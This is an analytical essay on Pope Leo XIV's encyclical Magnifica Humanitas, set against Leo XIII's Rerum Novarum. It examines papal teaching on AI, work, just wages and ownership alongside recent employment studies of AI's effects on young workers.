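# Pope Leo XIV on AI, work and wages: the "social question" of 1891 raised again

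## The social question of 1891 and why Leo XIV says AI raises it again

Pope Leo XIV, elected in May 2025, compares artificial intelligence with the industrial revolution and uses that comparison to make an argument about work, pay and the power of companies. He took his name from Leo XIII, who in 1891 published *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical on capital and labour. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter from a pope, among the most authoritative kinds of papal document. Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. The text came out ten days later.

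Catholic social teaching, which the Vatican also calls Social Doctrine, is the body of papal and church teaching on society and the economy. It began as a system with *Rerum Novarum* in 1891. Pius XI returned to that letter on its anniversary in 1931, as did John XXIII in 1961, Paul VI in 1971 and John Paul II in 1991. Leo XIV is therefore following a custom when he compares his own time to 1891, and the comparison alone is weak evidence that AI resembles the factory.

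### What Leo XIII answered in 1891

"The social question" was the nineteenth-century name for the poverty, insecurity and conflict that industrial wage labour brought, and for what justice required in response. A writer in the Jesuit magazine *America* recalls that many families had left small farming communities for the growing towns. There they depended on wages that an employer could cut or stop. In *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII explained how workers' position had become so weak. The old craft guilds had disappeared in the eighteenth century, no other body had taken over protecting their members, and hiring and trade had passed into a few hands. He called the result "a yoke little better than that of slavery itself". Workers had begun to organise against it. In 1889 London's dockers went on strike with the support of Henry Edward Manning, the Catholic archbishop of Westminster, who later influenced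 the encyclical.

Socialists proposed to end the misery by abolishing private property, and Leo XIII spent the first quarter of his letter refuting them. His main argument appeals to workers' own interest, since people work for pay in order to own something. If a labourer lives sparingly and buys land with his savings, the land is "his wages under another form", so a state that takes the land also takes his wages. He also argued from human nature that people need lasting possessions because they can foresee future needs and must provide for their children. He thought inequality of wealth was unavoidable and even useful, but he denied that the classes are natural enemies. In his view, capital and labour depend on each other and can live in harmony if each side fulfils its duties.

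In his 1891 letter, Leo XIII also criticized defenders of an unrestrained market, who held that any wage is fair if both sides agree to it. He wrote that a worker who takes too little because he fears something worse is "the victim of force and injustice". This argument is the root of the idea of a just wage, meaning pay that meets the needs of a worker and the worker's family, even if the worker has been driven to accept less. Leo XIII used the same reasoning to call for limits on working hours and for keeping young children out of factories. He based these positions on the dignity of the worker, arguing that an employer may not use people as things for gain and that workers have no right to consent to treatment that defeats the purpose of their lives. The letter has aged less well in its view that women are by nature suited to work in the home.

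Leo XIII held that private property carries social duties. The right to own money does not include a right to spend it as one likes, and whoever has more than the household's needs and standing require must give to the poor from what is left. But he classed this as a duty of charity, which the law could not enforce except in extreme need. He wanted the state to encourage as many people as possible to become owners, and to step in where a class suffers harm that nobody can prevent by other means, going no further than the remedy requires. The poor had the first claim on the state's protection, since the rich have other ways to protect themselves.

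Leo XIII put more hope in workers' associations than in any law. He held that people have a natural right to form them, so a government may not ban them as such, and he preferred that associations or boards, rather than officials, handle matters such as working hours and factory safety. He broadly endorsed trade unions, but his approval was narrower than that phrase suggests today. He suspected that secret leaders hostile to Christianity ran many of the existing unions, and he urged Catholic workers to found their own, in some cases together with employers.

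### From the choice of a name to the addresses of 2025

Leo XIV explained his choice of name on 10 May 2025, two days after his election. In *Meeting with the College of Cardinals*, Leo XIV (2025) said he had several reasons but chose it mainly because of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII "addressed the social question" during the first great industrial revolution. He said the church now offers its social teaching in response to "another industrial revolution" and to developments in AI that "pose new challenges for the defence of human dignity, justice and labour". He used the phrase "social question" only for the nineteenth century, and he mentioned the new industrial revolution and AI together without quite saying that AI is that revolution.

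The following week he treated the two subjects separately. The published text of his 16 May address to the diplomats accredited to the Holy See has three headings: peace, justice and truth (Vatican, 2025). He mentioned the name Leo and *Rerum Novarum* under justice, where he also spoke of "unworthy working conditions" and the gap between opulence and destitution. Under truth, he listed the ethical use of AI with migration and the protection of the planet as challenges that need everyone's cooperation. He also told the diplomats that a person's dignity is the same in or out of work, but he did not connect this to technology.

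The next day, 17 May, Leo XIV spoke to the Centesimus Annus Pro Pontifice Foundation, which promotes Catholic social teaching and is named after John Paul II's 1991 encyclical. He said that Leo XIII had sought peace through dialogue "between capital and labour, technology and human intelligence" (Vatican, 2025). The first pair is a fair summary of *Rerum Novarum*, but the second seems to project a concern of 2025 onto 1891, since Leo XIII mentioned scientific discoveries only in passing. Leo XIV then borrowed from Francis a list of present troubles that included disruptive innovation, job insecurity and precarious labour rights. He spoke of a "digital revolution" and asked for training in critical thinking to meet it, but he did not name AI.

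On 21 June he spoke to parliamentarians from 68 countries, and this time he devoted a part of the speech to AI. Leo XIV (2025), in *Audience with Members of Parliament*, described it as an instrument that should serve people, "not to diminish them, not to replace them". He went on to discuss memory, relationships and the lives of younger people without mentioning employment, although "not to replace them" could easily be read as a remark about jobs. Earlier in the speech, he cited *Rerum Novarum* on the gap between the wealthy few and the world's poor.

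Leo XIV (2025) said most about work on 23 October, in his *Address to Participants in the World Meeting of Popular Movements*. The meeting brings together grassroots groups from different countries that campaign for land, housing and work. He played on the Latin title of *Rerum Novarum*, which means "of new things". People at the centre of the world economy, he said, think of AI or robotics when they hear of new things, but from the periphery the new thing that matters is the demand for land, housing and work. He observed that even the poor may now carry AI in their pockets while their basic needs go unmet. He also corrected the emphasis of his own speech in May, saying that Leo XIII had concentrated on the situation of workers and not on industrial technology or new sources of energy.

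The Latin phrase *res novae*, from which *Rerum Novarum* takes its title, literally means "new things" but was also an ordinary expression for revolution. Leo XIII's first sentence is about "the spirit of revolutionary change", which had spread from politics to economics. *AI and the Worker* (National Catholic Register, 2026) interprets the "new things" of 1891 as the factory, the wage contract and concentrated wealth. That fits the body of the letter well enough, but the opening words refer to agitation and upheaval, so Leo XIV adapts the phrase when he applies it to inventions.

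He did not call AI a "new social question" in any of these five addresses. That label and others like it come from commentators. Aleteia's *Pope Leo XIV calls for a new 'Rerum Novarum'* (2025) reported that "many" saw the October speech as a *Rerum Novarum* for the present century, and a commentator in Fortune (2026) described *Magnifica Humanitas* in nearly the same words. A labour historian writing for the Global Sisters Report went further, stating that the pope had called AI the issue of workers in our time. This is a strong paraphrase, since on 10 May labour was one of three things he thought AI put under strain.

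### The comparison in May 2026

Leo XIV drew the parallel much more directly when he presented *Magnifica Humanitas* in person on 25 May 2026. In *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) recalled that his predecessor had looked at factory workers, their uprooted families and the new kinds of poverty produced by rapid industrial change, and had understood that the church could not stay at a distance. "Today we find ourselves facing a transformation of similar magnitude," he said, "with perhaps even greater consequences." A year earlier he had mentioned AI alongside a new industrial revolution, but here he treated AI as the transformation itself.

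He also said that his encyclical, like Leo XIII's, came from listening. The people he had heard included engineers, officials, parents and teachers. He had received troubling accounts of algorithms that denied people jobs, medical care and security because the data behind them were "tainted by prejudice and injustice". This was the speech's only direct reference to jobs in the present. He called for AI to be "disarmed", with a comparison to nuclear weapons, and meant that it should be freed from uses that dominate, exclude or kill. He used the factory as his model for the size of the change and the church's duty to respond, but many of the dangers he described had no counterpart in *Rerum Novarum*. He added that the church has no technical answers to offer.

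### How far the analogy holds

Labour historians interviewed by the National Catholic Reporter (2026) shortly before the encyclical appeared largely accepted the comparison between 1891 and the present. Joseph McCartin of Georgetown University saw "enormous parallels" in the changing world economy, technology that moves wealth upward, and tension over the migration that follows. Ken Homan, a Jesuit brother and historian at Saint Louis University, pointed to the severity of inequality in both periods. He also said that people promoting AI now use much the same language as nineteenth-century industrialists, who promised that their innovations would do away with inequality. Clete Kiley, a priest and chaplain to the Chicago Federation of Labor, said that protections for workers had not changed by 1891, even though the nature of work had.

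McCartin also said that the two popes had different movements to answer. Leo XIII was responding to the growth of socialism and wanted the church to mediate between the classes instead of siding with the elites. Leo XIV, in McCartin's view, has to answer various kinds of nationalism. This seems a fair observation, and it affects the argument because much of *Rerum Novarum* is a reply to socialism's remedy for the workers' condition, and nationalism is not a rival theory of wages or property in the way that socialism was.

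These comparisons mostly concern the setting in which a technology arrives. They do not establish that AI affects workers as the factory did, and the analogy is weaker on this point. The mill owner of 1891 paid badly and demanded long hours, but he could not run the mill without workers. Leo XIII relied on this dependence. He wrote that capital cannot do without labour and that states grow rich only through the labour of working people, and from the second claim he inferred that workers must share in the benefits they create. The dependence also gave workers some power, since a strike hurts an employer only while the employer needs the strikers. Displacement, the loss of jobs or tasks to machines or software, weakens that dependence. If a firm can do without its clerks, they have nothing to bargain with, however well it has treated them, and a rule about fair wages does not help people who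 cannot get hired.

Leo XIV conceded much of this in his October address, when he noted that the words "unemployment" and "exclusion" do not occur in *Rerum Novarum* because the problems of that time were exploitation and working conditions. "Today, however, exclusion is the new face of social injustice," he said, and he quoted Francis's judgement that the excluded are "not the 'exploited' but the outcast". He was speaking of poverty in general and did not blame AI for it. Still, the comparison with 1891 depends on this distinction between exploitation and exclusion, which he drew seven months before the encyclical came out.

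The contrast between exploitation and exclusion can also be overstated. Machines put people out of work in the nineteenth century too, and Leo XIII gave joblessness some attention, praising Catholics who helped working men to find "fitting and profitable employment". The old kind of exploitation also persists. Leo XIV told the popular movements that digital devices depend on coltan from the Democratic Republic of Congo, where its extraction involves child labour and paramilitary violence. Kiley's examples from the hospitality trade show both conditions within one industry. Some hotels have replaced desk clerks with kiosks. The hopeful example is that of banquet servers in Las Vegas, whom the hotels still need. With their employer's cooperation, they developed an app that arranges their shifts to suit them.

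Some of the arguments of 1891 do not depend on firms needing workers. Leo XIII's claims about dignity apply to a person without a job, and so does his rule that the poor come first in the state's care, which he based on their lack of other resources and not on what they produce. His proposal to spread ownership depends partly on that need. A family with property is less exposed when wages stop, but he described workers acquiring property by saving from their wages, so the proposal would need another starting point in an economy with much less paid work. The moral standard therefore carries over more easily than the economic reasoning meant to give workers a share, which applies only as far as firms still need them.

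AI companies are also harder for governments to control than the mills of 1891 were. Private wealth had great influence then too, and Leo XIII complained of a party that held "the whole of labor and trade" in its grasp. But a mill stood in one country, whose parliament could limit its hours. The companies that now build the leading AI systems are mostly private and sell across borders, so a firm's decision in one country can change jobs in many others whose governments have little power over it. Leo XIV did not make this argument about AI companies in the 2025 addresses. He came close in October, when he warned that competition among great powers and large corporations for lithium threatens the sovereignty of poor states, and when he doubted that unions, employers' associations, states or international bodies could deal with the problems of the excluded.

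The two popes also wrote at different stages of the change. When Leo XIII described the misery of most of the working class, factories had been running for about a century and the misery was plain to see. Leo XIV chose his name less than three years after the release of ChatGPT. If the parallel holds, his earlier start could matter a good deal, because the remedies of the first industrial age came slowly. Thomas Kochan, in *Heeding the pope's call to ensure AI protects human dignity*, an essay published by MIT's management school, calls *Rerum Novarum* the moral foundation of progressive labour laws such as the National Labor Relations Act, which protected American workers' right to organise. Many other forces lay behind that law, and Congress passed it in 1935, forty-four years after the letter. But an early warning has to rely more on forecasts, so Leo XIV's case depends far more than his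 predecessor's did on what AI does to people's work.

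## Why work matters and how AI is said to harm workers

Leo XIV (2026) argues in *Magnifica Humanitas*, mainly in paragraphs 148 to 154 and 165 to 169, that governments could not make up for large job losses just by replacing the lost wages. His argument combines a view of what work does for people with claims about what AI is doing to work, and the two need different kinds of support.

### What people lose besides a wage

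Work brings in money, but on this view it also helps people develop as persons, supports their families and ties them to a community. A public payment can replace only the money. So a society that grew rich while employing only a few people would harm everyone else, even if it met their material needs.

Most of this comes from John Paul II. His 1981 encyclical *Laborem Exercens*, written for the ninetieth anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, called human work "probably the essential key" to the social question. He distinguished the tools, techniques and products of work from the person who does it, and held that even the most monotonous job gets its value primarily from that person. He concluded that work exists for people and not people for work.

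John Paul II then described what work gives to the person, the family and society. He wrote that people who work change the world and also develop themselves, becoming "more a human being". Their earnings make family life possible, and children first learn to work at home. People also work with others in their country to add to what earlier generations built. He drew all this from the Book of Genesis, where God tells human beings to subdue the earth. Readers who don't share his faith can accept much of what he wrote about families and communities from ordinary experience, but his claim about human fulfilment depends more on theology. He also knew that work can degrade people, and gave forced labour in concentration camps as an example.

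John Paul II's treatment of unemployment explains why feeding people is not enough. He held that society owes unemployed workers and their families enough to live on, because the world's goods are for common use. He also called unemployment an evil "in all cases" and said the state and other bodies had a duty to act against it. That second duty would have little point if benefit payments repaired all the harm.

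The argument's weak spot is its definition of work. John Paul II counted any human activity that deserves the name, "whether manual or intellectual", including the daily labour of women at home. By that standard, someone who lives on a public grant while nursing a parent or running a youth club is working, and may be gaining most of the goods he described without having a paid job. The argument therefore needs the further claim that, for most people, unpaid activity is a poor substitute for employment. This may well be true, since a job brings regular obligations, colleagues and some evidence that other people need what one does. Research could support or weaken that claim about how people live, but employment figures could not refute the moral judgement that a society owes its members more than food and shelter.

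### Dignity and people who cannot work

In paragraphs 51 to 53 of the encyclical, Leo XIV insists that a person's dignity never depends on output, but in paragraph 149 he writes that work enhances dignity. These claims appear to conflict, because if work adds to dignity, people without work would seem to have less of it.

His answer lies in paragraph 52, where he distinguishes four senses of the word. The Vatican's *Dignitas Infinita* (2024), a declaration from its doctrinal office, defines them as follows:

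- Ontological dignity belongs to every person simply because he or she exists and God loves that person. Nothing can take it away.
- Moral dignity depends on how people use their freedom, and they can lose it by doing evil.
- Social dignity concerns living conditions. People in extreme poverty lack it, which is no judgement on them.
- Existential dignity concerns how people experience their own lives. Illness, addiction or a violent home can make a life feel undignified.

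The two statements are consistent once these senses of dignity are distinguished. A person's output does not affect their ontological dignity, but work can enhance the other kinds, since steady effort can build character, a wage can lift a family out of poverty, and being useful can give a person hope. John Paul II's phrase about becoming "more a human being" is harder to reconcile with this, because it seems to imply that the unemployed are less human. But the phrase makes sense if it refers to the abilities people develop, which the Vatican distinguishes from the human nature they receive as a gift.

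The distinction removes the contradiction but does less for people who cannot work. In the 2024 declaration, the Vatican affirmed that people who cannot use their capacities keep "a complete and inalienable dignity", and gave an unconscious person and an older person in distress as examples. This secures their claim to respect and care but does not supply the goods that other people get from a job. John Paul II went further for disabled people, asking employers and public authorities to offer them training and work suited to their abilities. He called it a serious form of discrimination to admit only the "fully functional" to work. Such training and work would help many people, but not those who can do no work at all.

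This last case is a problem for the wider argument. If only work can form people fully and tie them to a community, then those who can never work miss an important part of human life, even though their worth is equal. If family, friendship and worship can do this too, they could presumably do it for healthy people in a rich economy with few jobs, and joblessness would do less harm. A defender of the encyclical could reply that being unable to work is different from being able to work and finding that nobody wants you. This reply seems better, and it fits Leo XIV's emphasis on exclusion in his October 2025 address. But it attributes the harm to rejection rather than to the lack of work, so the argument would be weaker where people had chosen to live without a job.

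### Displacement

In January 2025, before Leo XIV's election, two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI and human intelligence. They wrote in paragraph 68 that AI "is currently eliminating the need for some jobs". They also saw a risk that human labour could lose its economic value as AI grows more powerful. The first claim is modest and concerns the present. The loss of labour's value is a forecast, and so is a rich society with work for only a few.

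The most detailed evidence on AI's current effect on jobs comes from the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. They ranked occupations by how easily language models could automate their tasks, divided them into five groups, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. They found no sign of widespread job loss. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth.

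Young workers have fared worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15% in the data for July 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap for experienced workers.

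Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines came mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people use it more to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues judged how people use AI in each occupation partly from records of what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they control for the education each occupation requires, although AI could be having its effect through education, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and national surveys show a smaller gap. But the gap kept widening long after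 interest rates had peaked, and it persists when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. AI looks like a better explanation than the others they tested, but nobody can yet say how much of the 19% is due to it. They add in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their own summary of the paper, that they do not know whether the trend will speed up, level off or reverse.

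The split by age is visible in customer service, among other occupations. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, used the same payroll data to show that older customer service representatives' employment held roughly steady or grew, while young representatives' employment fell. The institute also cites research that found similar effects, starting in 2022, on the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain.

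Canadian figures are milder. In the Statistics Canada study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that from November 2022 to December 2025, employment generally grew both in jobs that AI might take over and in jobs that it is more likely to assist. Growth was weaker for younger and less educated workers, and coding jobs grew overall but stagnated for people under 30. The Bank of Canada reports that unemployed people from occupations highly exposed to AI are finding it increasingly hard to get a new job, a problem that total employment figures can hide.

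Young Canadians are struggling for other reasons too. *The Weakest Link*, a study of the country's youth labour market, reports a sharp fall in vacancies for entry-level jobs such as cashier and shelf stocker. Its explanations include weak demand for new workers and faster productivity growth in the industries that employ many young people. Discussion of language models mostly concerns desk jobs rather than jobs like these, so a general rise in youth unemployment is poor evidence about AI unless a study also compares occupations.

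In Europe, researchers have mostly surveyed firms. Lebastard and Sondermann (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post for the European Central Bank, used a survey of about 5,000 firms to examine how using and investing in AI affect hiring and firing. The Cyprus Mail (2026) reported the result under the headline *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds*. The Banque de France (2026) also found little evidence in a euro-area survey that AI use leads to job losses. In manufacturing and services, firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. This could mean that AI helps firms grow, or only that growing firms buy more AI.

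French firms are less optimistic about the next few years. Genre and Parpais, also writing for the Banque de France, report on a survey of about 7,000 firms conducted between late February and early April 2026. Two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees already used generative AI, and firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over three years. These are only forecasts, but they deserve some weight because employers do the hiring.

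AI can replace workers, but it can also raise demand for labour by making them more productive. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that studies cannot yet determine the total effect, because they cover a short period and firms' use of AI is still modest. It sees an apparent slowdown in young people's employment, and the first layoffs attributable to AI, mainly in finance and IT. It also warns that some firms blame AI for layoffs they make for other reasons. In *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, a review of the American research, Brookings also describes the research as being at an early stage.

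The modest 2025 claim that AI is removing the need for some jobs is therefore plausible and has some support, but figures up to mid-2026 do not support the broader claim that AI is displacing workers generally. The best-documented change is that young people find it harder to enter certain occupations, which is closer to exclusion than to dismissal. Catholic tradition had already singled out this harm. John Paul II wrote in 1981 that unemployment is "particularly painful" when young people have trained for work and cannot find it, and he worried about graduates facing a drop in demand for their labour.

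The same encyclical gives a reason for caution about the forecast. John Paul II reported many experts' view that automation and other changes would affect work as much as the industrial revolution had, so Leo XIV's comparison is at least forty-five years old. John Paul II thought these changes might leave millions of skilled workers unemployed, "at least for a time". Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that employment continued and real wages rose through earlier waves of technology because people could turn to other tasks. They add that each wave has been different, and an AI that can learn those other tasks too would weaken the assurance that people will again have other work to turn to.

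### Deskilling and surveillance

In paragraph 150 Leo XIV describes what AI does to people who keep their jobs by quoting paragraph 67 of the Vatican's 2025 note. According to the note, current approaches to AI can "paradoxically deskill workers, subject them to automated surveillance" and confine them to rigid, repetitive tasks. This is paradoxical because companies advertise AI as relief from dull work. Instead, the note says, workers often have to adapt to the speed of the machines, which wears down their sense of control and their ability to innovate. The note is criticizing how companies now design and use AI, and the paragraph before the quoted one lists possible benefits, including new jobs and more time for creative tasks.

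Deskilling is a change in a job that leaves the worker using less skill and judgement than before. For example, an insurance clerk who used to decide claims might now approve whatever the software proposes. She still has a job and may earn the same pay, so she would look unharmed in all the employment studies above. To test whether AI deskills workers, researchers would have to observe what workers do before and after it arrives, or check how well they perform without it. The Vatican gives no figures in paragraph 67. A few clear cases would be enough to support its statement that AI "can" deskill workers, but its statement that AI "frequently" forces people to keep pace with machines depends on how common the problem is, which payroll data cannot show.

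An occupation could also lose skill without any individual job becoming simpler. If firms stop hiring juniors because AI can do their tasks, fewer people will get the practice that makes them experts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish between codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, and tacit knowledge, which they acquire through practice and from mentors. In payroll data, employment has fallen for young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge and risen for experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. The risk to skill is an inference from these figures, and any loss would take years to appear.

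Surveys can measure how many employers use software to monitor their staff, and how closely, but the moral objection to such monitoring does not depend on the results. In paragraph 93 of its note, the Vatican calls surveillance unjustifiable when its aim is to exploit people, restrict their freedom or benefit a few at the expense of the many. John Paul II gave the underlying reason in 1981, when he wrote that the error of early capitalism can return wherever people are "treated on the same level" as the material means of production. On this view, a monitoring system could raise output, and even pay, and still wrong the workers it tracks. However, evidence that a particular system protects workers from injury might change the judgement of its purpose.

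Neither complaint is unique to AI. John Paul II, writing about mechanisation and microprocessors, called technology an ally of workers that becomes "almost" an enemy when it takes their jobs, removes the incentive to creativity and responsibility, or makes them slaves of the machine. His test applies easily to AI, but because the tradition is long, the moral case does not depend on AI being unprecedented.

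### Rich and poor economies

Leo XIV adds in paragraph 153 that the change unfolds differently in rich and poor economies. The employment studies described here cannot test this because they cover only the United States, Canada and Europe. Even wealthy countries show some sign of diverging. The Banque de France found that in euro-area countries where firms had invested more in AI, firms also tended to plan more investment, with a correlation of 55%. It regards this as consistent with a widening gap in adoption. Slow adoption does not necessarily protect jobs, since a country that adopts AI slowly may keep its existing jobs for longer and still lose business to foreign competitors that use it.

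In 1981 John Paul II thought that new technical, economic and political conditions might slow the growth of prosperity in developed countries while bringing "relief and hope" to millions in poverty. Many people now fear the reverse. AI could bring similar relief if it gave poor countries cheap access to expertise they lack, but it could also remove the routine office and service jobs through which some of them hoped to grow. Both are forecasts, and the evidence from North American payrolls and European firms does little to show which is more likely.

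The argument about the value of work also applies differently in poor countries. A society can employ few people and still feed everyone only if it can afford to. Where the government has little tax revenue and few people have savings, workers who lose their jobs may also lose their means of survival, so the case for protecting them does not depend on a theory about work and human fulfilment.

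## Wages, ownership and the duties of firms, unions and states

People with no savings and no public support will take almost any job at almost any wage. Leo XIII based his case for a just wage on this fact, and Leo XIV begins his argument about AI and pay with it too.

### The just wage

Leo XIII rejected the view that any agreed wage is fair. He argued that labour is personal, because a worker's strength belongs to the worker, and also necessary, because the worker cannot live without the pay. If labour were only personal, a man could accept a tiny wage or none, just as he may choose not to work. But everyone has a duty to stay alive, and so a right to obtain what life requires, and the poor can obtain it only by working. Natural justice therefore requires that pay, whatever the two sides agree, be enough to support "a frugal and well-behaved wage-earner".

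This sets a minimum and leaves anything higher to negotiation. The minimum is low, since it covers only one thrifty person. Leo XIII mentioned a wife and children in his next paragraph, but he was describing a worker who earns enough to save and did not quite say that justice requires such a wage. Pius XI made the family part of the standard in his 1931 encyclical *Quadragesimo Anno*. This makes the just wage more humane but harder to apply. A salary that supports a single clerk may not support a clerk with three children, yet employers normally pay both the same. Child benefits and tax allowances can close some of that gap, so the just wage is already partly a matter for the state.

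### Pay at the top and income from capital

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV raises two problems that a wage floor cannot solve. The first is high pay for a few specialists alongside falling wages for many (paragraph 151), and the second is income from capital replacing income from labour (paragraph 160).

An engineer's large salary does not breach the just wage standard, and other people's falling wages breach it only when they drop below what a family needs. Leo XIII thought unequal wealth unavoidable, so an objection to the gap itself needs another reason. Leo XIV had offered one before the encyclical, in an interview with the Catholic news site Crux, which released an excerpt on 14 September 2025, according to the National Catholic Reporter. Truthdig's *‘What’s That About?’* recounts that, when asked about polarization, he pointed to the "continuously wider gap" between working-class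 incomes and those of the wealthiest. Lamb's *Pope Leo criticizes huge CEO salaries in first interview as Catholic leader* shows that he saw this as one of several causes of polarization.

He illustrated the gap with executive pay. He told Crux that chief executives might have earned four to six times as much as their workers sixty years ago, and now earn 600 times as much as the average worker. Fortune quotes him calling the second figure "the last figure I saw". Such ratios vary widely depending on which companies and workers are counted, so his are better taken as an illustration than as evidence. He also asked what it meant that Elon Musk, to whom Tesla had offered a pay package worth $1 trillion, might become the first trillionaire. If wealth is the only thing that still has value, he said, "we're in big trouble". These remarks were about society's priorities and cohesion. They do not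 set a maximum pay ratio, and they would still apply if every Tesla employee earned a just wage.

The shift from labour income to capital income is a harder problem for the tradition. When software does a clerk's work, the money that paid the clerk goes to the firm's owners and the software's supplier, and rules about fair wages do not apply to it. Leo XIII's answer to concentrated wealth was to spread ownership. He expected this to divide property more evenly, raise output because people work harder on what belongs to them, and keep workers in their own country. But he was thinking of land. Shares in AI companies, held by workers or by a public fund, might divide property more evenly, but a few shares would not give a clerk something of his own to work on, as land would. Leo XIII also limited redistribution, calling it "unjust and cruel" for a state to tax away more of an owner's property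 than is fair. He did not say how much is fair, so his letter permits a tax on the profits of automation but does not settle its rate.

### Data work and mining

AI depends on workers with little bargaining power, whom Leo XIV discusses in paragraphs 173 and 179. They do data work, which includes labelling data, training models and moderating content. Leo XIII's reasoning in 1891 closely fits their situation. He wrote of a worker who accepts harsh terms because "an employer or contractor will afford him no better", and an AI company can buy data work through contractors in countries where people have few alternatives.

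The standard allows a company to pay less where living costs are lower, as long as the pay can support a family there. For people paid by the task, the test has to be what they earn in a week, counting the hours they spend waiting for tasks, because a decent rate per label is little use to someone who gets few labels to do. The standard is less clear about who owes the money. The contractor is the employer, but a client that sets a price too low for the contractor to pay a just wage surely shares the responsibility.

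Leo XIII held that workers were owed not only fair pay but also rest that matched the "wear and tear" of their work, and he objected to labour so excessive that it dulls the mind as well as wearing out the body. That would support shorter shifts for a moderator who watches violent videos all day, even a well-paid one. He specifically mentioned people who mine coal, stone and metals, who he thought should work shorter hours because the labour is so hard on their health. The miners who extract minerals for today's devices have the same claim, and his demand to keep children out of workshops applies with more force to the child labour in Congolese coltan mining that Leo XIV condemned in October 2025. These duties are harder to apply to a company that buys chips than to a mill owner who could see his workers, because the company may be many suppliers away from the mine.

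### Ownership of algorithms and data

The universal destination of goods is the principle that the world's goods are meant for everyone, so private property is legitimate but carries a duty to serve all. In paragraphs 65 to 67, Leo XIV extends it to patents, algorithms, platforms and data. These can still be owned, but their owners have to justify how they use them, as landowners do with land.

The extension from land to algorithms is reasonable, and in one respect the case for sharing algorithms is stronger. A small field cannot support two families, but any number of people can use an algorithm without wearing it out, so excluding people from it needs a stronger justification. The usual justification is that nobody would pay to develop an algorithm if everyone could copy it. This is a good argument for exclusive control for some period, but a poor one for permanent control.

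Leo XIII defended property by arguing that a labourer's land is his wages in another form. That argument is also awkward for AI companies, because it implies that the people who wrote, labelled or otherwise produced the data have some claim on what companies make from it. Licence fees, a tax, open access for researchers and public ownership would each honour that claim in a different way, and the argument gives no grounds for choosing among them.

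Subsidiarity is the principle that higher bodies should support families, associations and local communities without taking over what these can do themselves. People usually invoke it against the state. In paragraphs 71 and 72 Leo XIV also applies it to technology companies, because a private platform can now be the higher body. Suppose a hospital buys software that sets nurses' shifts by rules the supplier fixes centrally. The ward sister who used to arrange the shifts knows, unlike the supplier, which nurse has a sick child. Under subsidiarity, the software would help her decide but leave the decision with her. The principle therefore offers a remedy for the complaint about deskilling, because a company can use it to identify which decisions to leave to workers.

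### Who must do what

Leo XIV addresses states and international bodies in eight paragraphs (153, 154, 158, 159, 162 to 164, and 168), firms in three (152, 156 and 157) and unions in one (155). Counting paragraphs is a crude measure, but it suggests a change from Leo XIII, who put more hope in workers' associations than in law.

Firms decide whether to automate, so their duties come first. They are responsible for how AI affects their workers as well as their costs, and they owe help to the people whose jobs it removes. A firm that introduces AI lawfully and profitably may still have acted unjustly.

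A single employee can do little to enforce this, which is why unions matter. Leo XIII thought people form associations because they know their own weakness. He disliked strikes, which he said hurt trade and often led to violence, but he concluded that the law should remove their causes in good time. Timing matters even more with AI, because a union can bargain over a new system only while the employer still needs its members.

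States have to act where firms and unions cannot, for example when a firm closes or workers have no union. International bodies have to act where a single state cannot, because the client, the contractor and the mine may be in three different countries. Leo XIV has continued to argue for this since the encyclical. In September 2026 he backed an international agenda on automation's effects on jobs, care work and young people, according to Perfil's *El papa León XIV apoyó seis iniciativas para afrontar el impacto* (2026). In Argentina that November, he urged governments to make access to work a priority, according to Open Magazine's *Pope Leo XIV Warns Unregulated AI Puts Jobs and Workers’ Dignity* (2026).

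### Cash assistance and a basic income

In paragraph 149, Leo XIV says that cash assistance cannot be the only response to job losses, because work gives people more than income. This rules out a policy of letting jobs disappear and sending people money instead. A government could still provide a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, if it also tried to create and preserve jobs, but the paragraph does not endorse a basic income.

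A basic income would also change the argument for the just wage. It would do what Leo XIII wanted, since workers who can live without a job can refuse a bad one, and fewer would accept harsh terms from "fear of a worse evil". But he derived the wage floor from the premise that the poor have no other way to live. If the state pays everyone enough to live on, that premise is no longer true, and by his own reasoning a worker could fairly accept very little. Employers might then cut pay and leave taxpayers to make up the difference. Anyone who wanted to keep the floor would need another reason for it, perhaps that workers deserve a fair share of what they help to produce.

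### A hypothetical support centre

A hypothetical customer support centre employs 100 people at $40,000 a year each and replaces 60 of them with an AI system that costs $600,000 a year. It saves $2.4 million in wages in the first year, or $1.8 million after paying for the AI. Retraining each displaced worker for $10,000 would cost $600,000 and reduce the saving to $1.2 million. These figures ignore severance pay, set-up costs and taxes, and they assume that the AI does the work equally well.

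The case is a small example of what Leo XIV means by capital income replacing labour income. Before any spending on retraining, $2.4 million that used to be paid in wages now goes to the company ($1.8 million) and the AI supplier ($600,000).

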